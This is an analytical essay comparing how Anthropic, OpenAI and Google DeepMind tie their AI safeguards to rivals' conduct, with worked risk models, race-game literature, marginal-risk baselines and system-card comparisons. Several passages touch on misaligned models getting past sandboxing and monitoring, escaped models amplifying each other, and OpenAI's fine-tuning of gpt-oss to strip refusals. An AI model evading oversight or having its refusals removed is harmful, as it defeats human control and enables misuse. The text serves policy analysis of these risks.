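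The recommendations for the industry go much further. Anthropic thinks every developer of the most capable models should be able to argue strongly that the models would not make even users backed by a powerful state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but stresses that the field as a whole must adopt it.

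Rivals' conduct can also affect how much security Anthropic recommends. It calls for protecting model weights from the strongest plausible thieves who are outside any credible safety regime for the industry. If governments brought all the leading developers under such a regime, those companies would not have to treat each other as threats, so each would have fewer attackers to plan for.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and commits to stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

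### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out when Anthropic will go higher. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, at a time when Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
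| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

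A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI that only keeps progress from slowing down does not count. Until some developer has such a model or is close to one, only general upleveling can apply. For example, if every competitor now adopted excellent safeguards for its biology models, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to catch up, at comparable cost, but Appendix A would not require it to hold back a release in the meantime.

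To show that it is in the lead, Anthropic has to show that no competitor has a comparable model. This is hard because a model that can automate research is extremely useful inside the company that built it, and a rival might use one for months before outsiders hear of it. Anthropic also needs less evidence to stop waiting than to start. It has to wait only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it may stop once it "no longer believe[s]" that the lead is significant. A credible rumour about a competitor could be enough to end the wait.

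Anthropic's commitment for the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures takes effect only if Anthropic finds that all of them do. Suppose five competitors are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one's case for safety. If its doubts about the five are independent, the chance that all five cases are sound is only about 59%, which is hardly strong evidence. A single competitor that disclosed nothing would keep the commitment from taking effect, even if that competitor and all the others were careful. If the commitment did take effect, Anthropic would only have to match its competitors "as far as we can tell", after its best efforts to assess them.

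General upleveling needs the least evidence because it concerns one competitor and one safeguard, and the competitor has good reason to publish news that reflects well on it. Williams and Freund consider it a valuable addition because it supports a "race to the top". But Anthropic still has to know that a rival's new filter reduces risk significantly better than its own, and roughly what it would cost to build. Competitors may be much less willing to share those details than to describe the filter.

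None of these scenarios describes the situation for which OpenAI wrote its clause, in which several developers are roughly level and one is reckless. In that situation, Anthropic would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards, so Appendix A would only require it to adopt good ideas from the more careful ones. Anthropic's unconditional commitments would remain, and it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026, after readers found the wording ambiguous, it clarified this point and explained on its page of policy updates that it had always been free to pause (Anthropic, 2026). But every developer has that freedom, and it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

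Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to rely on its best judgement. It hopes other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, as it intends to do. Commitments of this kind work better when each company reveals more, so the appendix is partly an invitation to competitors to disclose more about their safeguards.

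### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Appendix A can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. If the company wants to go ahead with a risky model because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it argues this in a Risk Report, an assessment of its models that it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic calls this argument a marginal risk analysis and defines it as a claim that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

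Two things together trigger extra duties: Anthropic has determined that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

- what Anthropic knows about how its capabilities and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk;
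- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for information. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is the strongest procedural check on arguments about rivals at any of the three companies. OpenAI requires no such approval in advance, and Google DeepMind doesn't name who would decide.

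The procedure's evidence requirements are weaker. Anthropic has to report "what we know" about its competitors, which may be very little. It doesn't promise to confirm that a rival's safeguards are poor before relying on that claim, or to stay better protected than the rival. The board and the Trust could reject a comparison based on thin evidence, but the policy sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be.

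Anthropic can also avoid the extra duties in some cases. It determines whether the risk across the industry is high, and doesn't have to provide the additional analysis if it finds that it isn't. It also judges whether marginal risk played a major role or only a part. And because it doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model, the full comparison with competitors might become public some months after the release it helped to justify. However, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk, so it can't properly use the comparison as a reason to omit the total risk.

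There is no clear sign that Anthropic has used this procedure. Anthropic's updates page runs to late May 2026, and the change log in version 3.4 runs to early July. Both record changes in how the company handles Risk Reports, but neither mentions a report that the board and the Trust approved on these grounds. In July, Anthropic still maintained that the situation behind its collective-action argument had not arisen. This is only indirect evidence, because Anthropic would disclose any reliance on marginal risk in the Risk Report itself.

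### What happens when a developer doesn't know

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer each have a model that can automate AI research, and the third developer discloses almost nothing about its safeguards. Without that information, OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that this developer lacks comparable safeguards, so section 4.3 doesn't let it relax its stricter rule. Anthropic can't show that all its competitors have contained the risk, so its stricter commitment in Appendix A, to match them or wait, doesn't take effect.

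Anthropic's old footnote worked much more like OpenAI's clause. If the company couldn't tell whether a rival had equivalent safeguards, it had no grounds to lower its own. The rewrite lowered the starting point and also changed who has to make a case about a rival. That used to be anyone at Anthropic who wanted weaker safeguards, and now it is anyone who wants the stronger ones under Appendix A.

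This affects what each company gains from investigating its competitors. If OpenAI wants to use its clause, it has to find evidence. If Anthropic would rather not delay a model, it gains nothing under its commitment by learning that its competitors are well protected. It may well investigate anyway, because it wants to learn from them and its staff care about the answer.

OpenAI's clause gives developers with poor safeguards a reason to hide them, since OpenAI then stays bound by its own more demanding rules. Fear of bad publicity probably gives them a stronger reason. Anthropic's approach encourages developers with good safeguards to disclose them, because Anthropic has to keep up if enough developers do so.

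Both contrasts are less sharp in practice. Under section 4.2, OpenAI can take public evidence of a rival's weakness into account without meeting the strict standard of proof. Anthropic can be as cautious as it likes when the facts are unclear. Google DeepMind has set no default. Its reviewers can decide how confident they must be before giving weight to a rival's apparent weakness, so missing information could push its decision either way.

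### The dispute over the rewrite

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the rewrite in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. He said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had recently voiced similar concerns, and that both suggested no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

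Kaplan's argument supports having an exception for reckless competitors, but Anthropic's policy already had one in a footnote. The footnote would have let the company lower its requirements if rivals were advancing rapidly without equivalent safeguards and endangering the world. Kaplan needs another reason for rewriting the policy instead of using the footnote.

Williams and Freund argue that an escape clause tempts a company to play down its marginal risk. This is a fair objection to the footnote, but it also applies to the rewrite, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small. The rewrite is an improvement because Anthropic now has to publish the comparison, and the board and the Trust have to approve it if it matters enough.

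Other critics cared more about trust. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as tying the company to the mast, and that people had made career decisions based on it. They had expected Anthropic to revise its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Some also concluded that if the leadership can rewrite the policy whenever it thinks a pause would be unwise, the real condition for a pause has always been the leadership's opinion. Defenders answered that anyone should expect a new kind of policy to change radically, and that people who promoted such commitments had openly discussed escape clauses.

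The published versions partly support the critics. People who relied on the 2023 policy had good reason to think that a competitor's recklessness would make no difference outside an extreme emergency, since Anthropic had said almost exactly that. From October 2024, a footnote showed that the promise was conditional. Yet when Anthropic later explained its rewrite of the policy, it described the old version as unconditional, writing that it had required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Many people had understood the policy that way, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

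Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for others, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They worry that other developers will cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports in exchange.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that companies' policies would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and that they might at least be the best protection available if it was weak.

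If regulation was the aim, it matters how hard Anthropic campaigns for it. Williams and Freund find that its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning implies, though they acknowledge that the political climate is difficult. The rewrite arguably loosened Anthropic's obligations to campaign. Under the old footnote, if the company had decided to lower its safeguards because of a rival, it would have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Under the current policy, Anthropic says it will strive to advance its recommendations, and if it relies on marginal risk, it has to report what steps it took but no longer has to show that they were significant.

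## How a rival's weak safeguards change the risk, and the cost of misjudging them

OpenAI's clause is based on the assumption that a lax rival limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find this intuitive but think it holds only under certain conditions, several of which are doubtful. The type of harm matters most. An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can try another model, so a lax rival makes a careful developer's filters less useful. But if a misaligned model does damage by itself, one company's carelessness does almost nothing to reduce the value of another's precautions.

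### Misuse, where attackers can choose

Suppose two equally capable models are on the market, every attacker tries both, and each model's chance of blocking an attacker is independent of the other's. An attacker fails only if both models block the attempt. If the rival's model blocks 20% of attackers and the developer's blocks 95%, both block 19% (0.2 × 0.95), so 81% succeed. Cutting the developer's blocking rate to 50% raises the attackers' success rate by only 9 percentage points, to 90%.

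In general, if the developer blocks a share *a* of attackers and the rival blocks a share *b*, the share who succeed is 1 − *ab*. Cutting *a* therefore raises that share by the cut times *b*. Here the cut was 45 points and *b* was 0.2, so the share rose by 9 points. OpenAI's premise is exactly right only when *b* is zero. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, *b* is close to zero, because anyone can strip out the safeguards.

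One lax rival is enough to greatly reduce how much a developer's own safeguards lower the total risk. If a developer has three rivals that each block 90%, any cut in its own risk lowers the total by about 73% as much. If a fourth rival that blocks only 20% joins them, the figure drops to about 15%. This is the best argument for having a competitor-adjustment clause, since the caution of the other three can't make up for the fourth.

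Even so, 9 points is not obviously negligible. The two models together used to stop 19 attackers in 100 and now stop 10. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for judging increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as percentages, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The result also depends on how attackers behave. Suppose that only skill matters, so that anyone who can beat the stronger model can also beat the weaker one. The weaker model then determines how many attackers succeed. If the rival blocks 20% of attackers, 80% succeed whether the developer blocks 95% or 50%, so the developer can weaken its safeguards without letting more attackers succeed, as long as they remain stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective makes most sense in this case. But if half of the attackers know only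 the developer's model, perhaps because it is more famous, they can't take advantage of the rival's weaker safeguards. Lowering the developer's block rate from 95% to 50% then raises their success rate from 5% to 50%.

| How attackers behave | Success before and after the cut, if the rival blocks 20% | The same, if the rival blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All try both models, with independent chances | 81% → 90% | 14.5% → 55% |
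| All try both models, and only skill matters | 80% → 80% | 10% → 50% |
| Half try only the developer's model, and the rest try both with independent chances | 43% → 70% | 9.75% → 52.5% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but Williams and colleagues give reasons to think that real attackers differ from the convenient case. Attackers may not know that the rival's model can help them, since information about dangerous capabilities is not always public. Switching may also be hard, especially from a hosted service to an open model that attackers have to run themselves. Williams and colleagues consider it least likely that a second weak model would give attackers nothing extra. Models have different strengths, so an attacker might combine two of them to do what neither could do alone. In that case, the second developer to relax its safeguards would create a new danger as well as duplicating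 the existing one.

### Harms that each developer causes separately

The calculation gives a very different result for accidents. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through a misaligned model, and the developer, independently, has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.95%. If the developer relaxes its controls and its own chance rises to 3%, the total rises to 7.85%. The developer has added 2 percentage points to its own risk and 1.9 to the total. The two increases differ only because both companies might cause a catastrophe, and the total counts that case once.

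If the rival were four times as likely to cause a catastrophe, at 20%, 1.6 of the 2 points would still count toward the total risk. The developer's own care stops mattering only when the rival is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues point out that if two models each have a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, the overall probability is roughly double that of one model. They add that several escaped models might make things worse by exchanging code or amplifying each other's behaviour, so simply adding the risks may understate the total. The risk of everyday accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, depends on how many people use a risky model. A second risky model leaves that risk unchanged only if it doesn't expose more people.

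Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, but section 4.3 does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI worries about an autonomous model with strong cyber abilities because it might get past the company's own sandboxing and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. A badly built sandbox at another company is therefore no reason for OpenAI to weaken its own. Google DeepMind handles this better in its framework because it leaves rivals out when assessing models that speed up AI research.

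Theft of model weights can mostly be treated like misuse, since a thief who can easily steal a rival's equally good model has less need of the developer's. The concept of marginal risk fits loss of control poorly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely a harm is without language models and then how much they add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

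A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to laboratories that experiment on viruses. It argues that if a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another laboratory is equally careless doesn't make that risk acceptable. The post also argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total.

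A reply to the post disputes that last step. It assumes that three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, that each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough, and that the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds very little. But this comparison is about whether the third developer should exist, and its safeguards still matter a lot. If it raised its chance of success from 10% to 40%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 89% to about 79%, because it is as likely as the others to build such an AI first. A competitor-adjustment clause concerns safeguards, so the reply gives little support to such a clause.

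### What a wrong reading costs

In the misuse example, suppose the developer believes that its rival blocks 20% of attackers when the rival blocks 90%. The developer cuts its own blocking from 95% to 50% and expects the attackers' success rate to rise by 9 percentage points. It actually rises from 14.5% to 55%, because the rival would have blocked most of the attackers that the developer now lets through.

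The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the developer thinks the rival blocks 90% when it really blocks 20%, it keeps its own safeguards at 95%, and 81% of attackers succeed instead of the 90% who would if it lowered them. The company spends money on safeguards that add less safety than it expected and may lose some customers, but the public is no worse off, unless the developer's lead is an important protection.

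This asymmetry is a good reason for a high standard of proof. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival blocks only 20% and a 10% chance that it blocks 90%. The expected increase in success is then about 12 points, and a third of that comes from the 10% chance that the developer is wrong about the rival's safeguards being weak.

Mistakes about capability have the same effect as mistakes about safeguards. Suppose the rival's model does let 80% of attackers through, but is weaker than the developer thinks and gives useful help to only half of them. It is then no more dangerous than a model that is as capable as the developer assumed but blocks 60% of attackers, and the developer's cut adds 27 points instead of 9. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely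 crossed the capability threshold. A company that has trouble judging its own model's capability will have more trouble judging a competitor's.

Errors are also likely to lean in the more dangerous direction, toward underestimating a rival's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's total protection will tend to look weaker than it is. Williams and colleagues add that companies may overrate their own measures and underrate those of others, and that competitive pressure could make this worse. Even a method that is right on average would cause problems, because a developer has reason to use the clause only when its estimate of a rival's safeguards is low, and too many of those estimates will be underestimates.

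For accidents, misjudging a rival's safeguards hardly changes the result. The developer's relaxed controls add 1.9 percentage points to the overall risk if the rival's chance of catastrophe is 5%, and 1.98 points if it is 1%. A rival's internal controls are very hard to see from outside, but a developer has little reason to cite them anyway.

### How two developers can drag each other down

If two developers adopt OpenAI's rule and judge each other's safeguards correctly, neither can use the rule to become less protective than the other. Suppose one blocks 95% of attackers, the other blocks 90%, and "more protective" means at least one percentage point higher. The first could drop to 91%, but the second could not use the rule to relax its safeguards, because it would have to be more protective than the first. The first could drop further if the second relaxed for some other reason.

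Now suppose both developers start out blocking 95% of attacks, and each underestimates the other's rate by 20 points. They take turns lowering their own rate to one point above their estimate of the other's, each believing it is still the more protective of the two. The first developer estimates its rival at 75% and drops to 76%. The second estimates the first at 56% and drops to 57%. The first then drops to 38%, and the second to 19%. After two moves each, an attacker who tries both models has a 93% chance of success, up from just under 10%.

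OpenAI's other main condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, ought to stop this early. If the first developer assumes that attackers' chances against each model are independent, it will calculate that its first cut raises their success from 29% to 43%, an increase that is hard to dismiss. But if it assumes that success depends only on attackers' skill, it will calculate no increase, since its model still seems harder to beat than the rival's. It could also lower its safeguards one point at a time, so that no single step adds more than a point to attackers' success.

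One company with poor information can start the decline. Suppose the second developer judges the first's safeguards accurately. When the first drops to 76%, the second may correctly conclude that it can go to 77%. The first sees this as 57% and drops to 58%, and so on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a related problem. When companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

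A required margin of safety would prevent this decline. If each developer had to keep its safeguards at least 20 points above its estimate of the rival's, a 20-point error would leave both where they started. In general, the decline stops if the required margin is at least as large as the largest likely error. OpenAI's clause sets no margin, so a company that misjudges its rival could comply with almost no margin.

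Public acknowledgement could also stop the decline if it is specific enough. Suppose the first developer announces that it has moved to 76% because its rival is at 75%, and gives evidence for both figures. The rival can show that it is really at 95%, and it learns that the first developer is at 76%, not 56%, so both estimates are corrected and the floor is restored.

But OpenAI doesn't have to name the rival, and a company that doesn't recognise itself in an announcement can't correct it. The rival may also not want to publish details of its filters or security just to win the argument. A vague announcement could make things worse, because every other developer would learn from it that OpenAI had just relaxed its safeguards, which is the kind of evidence their own clauses call for. Even a successful correction comes after OpenAI has weakened its safeguards.

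### Cooperation when monitoring is poor

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that hold down production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from another firm's overproduction or from weak demand.

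The firms can still cooperate if they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrain output again. Each firm has no reason to cheat because the higher risk of setting off a price war exactly offsets the gain from producing a little more. In equilibrium no firm cheats and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to go through with them anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

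Safeguards resemble the cartel's restraint in that each developer may be willing to accept the burden if the others do. The model suggests that if developers monitor each other through noisy signals and relax their safeguards when a rival appears lax, they will sometimes relax them when nobody has been lax. It also suggests a limit on the safeguards they can sustain even while they are cooperating. Green and Porter's firms produce more than a perfect monopoly would, because this makes price wars rarer and shorter.

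Two features make the cartel's arrangement bearable, and competitor-adjustment clauses lack both. First, price wars end on a known date, whereas OpenAI's clause sets no date for restoring its safeguards. Second, all the firms see the same price, which Green and Porter treat as necessary for the firms to agree on whether cooperation is in effect. AI developers mostly form private impressions of each other, so one may think cooperation has broken down while another thinks it is going well. A shared public signal, such as a common test they all trust, would bring them closer to the cartel's position.

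The comparison is also limited because a price war hurts the firms and benefits their customers, whereas if AI developers all relaxed their safeguards, they would save money and the public would carry much of the risk. The threat to relax safeguards is therefore a weaker deterrent than the threat of a price war, and acting on it after misjudging a rival does more harm.

### Whether it is safer to know more about rivals

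A well-known model of AI races seems to imply that better information about rivals makes disaster more likely, even if misreading them is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams' "enmity" measures how much each minds losing to another. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

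The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about capability. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and the range of capability is twice as wide as the advantage a team could get by abandoning safety. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, and if each also knows its rival's, it is 42%. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts safety only if its own is low. A team with low capability can lead only if its rival is also weak, which is less likely than the two teams being close in capability.

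Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity is lower and skimping on safety brings a large advantage. Open information can then be safer than private information. With half the enmity and a capability range a quarter as wide, the formulas give a risk of 67% if everyone knows everything and 78% if each team knows only itself. The authors add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach.

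In the original model, the highest score always wins. The main later reply, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), lets the weaker side win some of the time and varies how decisive a small lead is. In this model, open information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because states often discover that one is far ahead and compete less.

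Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik is an example of the opposite case, in which the United States learned from the launch that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and hurried its own satellite programme.

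Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when the loser's safety affects the overall risk, both sides invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. Developers that can each cause a disaster separately are in this situation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models races between states, finds that a laggard delays using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. So how close the rivals are in capability, and how much they dislike losing to each other, can matter as much as what they know.

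All of these models concern knowledge of capabilities, but the clauses require knowledge of safeguards, which has different effects. A developer that learns its rival is nearly as capable has a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival is well protected removes an excuse to relax its own safeguards. Knowledge of safety practices also rewards caution in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which models teams that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. There is some chance that others find out a team is unsafe, and its products then lose their market.

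Even accurate information that a rival has weak safeguards can lead a developer to weaken its own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 participants. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they played unsafe moves.

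When players were level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 1.8. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the risk fell on the player who took it rather than on the public, so the result only suggests how companies might behave. But it fits the worry about misreading rivals. If people become careless when they think a rival is, a careful company that looks careless makes its rivals less careful, which it could have avoided by showing its safeguards.

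Armstrong and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't apply directly to knowledge of safeguards. Knowing a rival's safeguards accurately prevents mistaken cuts, which are the most harmful ones in the misuse example, and leaves only those that a truly lax rival justifies. But information about safeguards tends to come with information about capabilities. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 why Astra needed stronger safeguards, it also told its competitors how capable the model was. A developer that shares enough to prove its safeguards are good may also reveal how close the race is.

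### OpenAI's comparison with other open models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss in detail with rivals' models before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that refusals would offer little protection, because an attacker could train them away. They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

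OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold.

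In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but not by much. It matched Kimi K2 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and was clearly better than all three other open models on a new troubleshooting test. It scored below o3 on every internal biology test but one. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek with browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints.

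OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how the company used these results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not bring the model to High capability. The company also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

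They did not retrain the rivals' models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. For a release decision, this error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss seem to add more to what attackers could already do than it did. It would also be on the cautious side for a competitor-adjustment clause, because a developer that underrates its rival's capability has a weaker case for relaxing its own safeguards.

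Still, the study leaves out the hardest part of what section 4.3 requires. OpenAI could download the rivals' models and test them as often as it liked. It compared only what the models could do, not their safeguards, because it assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. It could not download a closed rival's model, and it would have to compare safeguards as well. Even with downloadable models, Wallace and colleagues call their results noisy. Some margins of error were several points wide, and the ranking of the models changed from test to test.

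### The rising baseline

Wallace and colleagues end with a warning about their own method. If developers consider only marginal risk, a series of open releases could raise capabilities to High or Critical without a clear jump in any one release. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

Suppose each developer may release a model if it raises the risk by no more than 2 percentage points over what is already available. Ten such releases can add 20 points, even if every developer follows the rule. If the allowance is instead a share of the existing risk, say 10%, each increase is larger than the last, and the risk nearly doubles after seven releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls the practice a "slippery slope", above all for open weights, which a developer can't recall.

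The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to a shift from fixed "pre-AI" baselines to "post-AI" ones, which include the most dangerous models already available and so rise with each release. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes a similar distinction between fixed historical standards and marginal risk, and according to Williams and colleagues, it recognises that marginal comparisons could lead to "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk could rise undetected across the industry.

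Other industries mostly avoid this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, a much stricter standard than the worst competitor. The law may not accept the marginal argument either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine could truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

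A defender of the marginal-risk approach can answer that the baseline really is rising. If a dangerous open model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a similar one won't remove it, and a fixed baseline would burden a developer with protections that do little good. The defender is right about what a single release changes, but that doesn't establish how much total risk is acceptable. If each developer considers only the risk it adds, someone has to keep track of the total.

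OpenAI's capability thresholds limit how far small steps can go before the company must add safeguards, but above a threshold, section 4.3 brings back the moving baseline. Models can reach a threshold quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had tested to be well below High in cybersecurity, and thirteen months later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

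## What a rival's published documents reveal about its safeguards

A developer that wants to cite a rival's weak safeguards needs to know roughly how many attackers the rival stops, and the easiest place to look is the rival's own publications. These can be long (Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages), but they rarely include that number, and they are usually vaguest about the safeguards that users can't see.

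A framework covers a developer's future models in general, so a competitor can mostly learn from it what kinds of protection to expect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists ways the company protects unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs, but doesn't explain how hard these would be to defeat. It also cites security certifications a competitor will recognise, such as ISO 27001. These are general standards for companies that hold sensitive data, and they don't show whether a hostile state could steal a model. Google DeepMind's security levels are easier to compare because they refer to how capable the attacker is, but a recommended level is not evidence that the company has reached it.

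A system card covers a particular model at its release. It usually has the most detail on built-in safeguards, because a developer can test how often a model refuses and publish the scores. It also describes the filters around the model and some attempts to bypass them.

Developers also publish separate reports on particular safeguards, which can be much more specific. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which make it harder to steal a very large file unnoticed. But a developer chooses when to write such a report, usually to announce a new measure or explain an incident, so a competitor can infer very little from the lack of one.

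Anthropic's Risk Reports have the widest scope. For each model they cover, Anthropic has to list its security, deployment and alignment measures and discuss how well they work. The facts can be up to 30 days old on publication, and the next report may not come for six months, so a competitor could be relying on a description that is seven months old. If a new model is significantly more capable or risky than those already covered, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between reports.

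### Two system cards side by side

Two system cards show how far rivals' safeguards can be compared using published documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July.

| Kind of safeguard | What a competitor could compare | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Each model's scores on its own developer's tests | Which model refuses more reliably |
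| Surrounding safeguards | Whether both companies filter biology and cyber requests, fall back on weaker models, and give selected users more access | What share of determined attackers gets past the whole system |
| Weight protection | Broad types of security control | Which thieves each company could stop |
| Internal controls | Some results on how the models behave in tests of misalignment | Which of OpenAI's internal runs had monitoring |

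The scores are hard to compare because each company writes its own tests and applies its own policies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on requests for help with violent crime, meaning about 93% of its answers complied with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI built this test from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and ran it without the finished product's filters. It warns that even scores from its own earlier system cards may not be directly comparable. A competitor's model could score 99% on an easier test without being safer.

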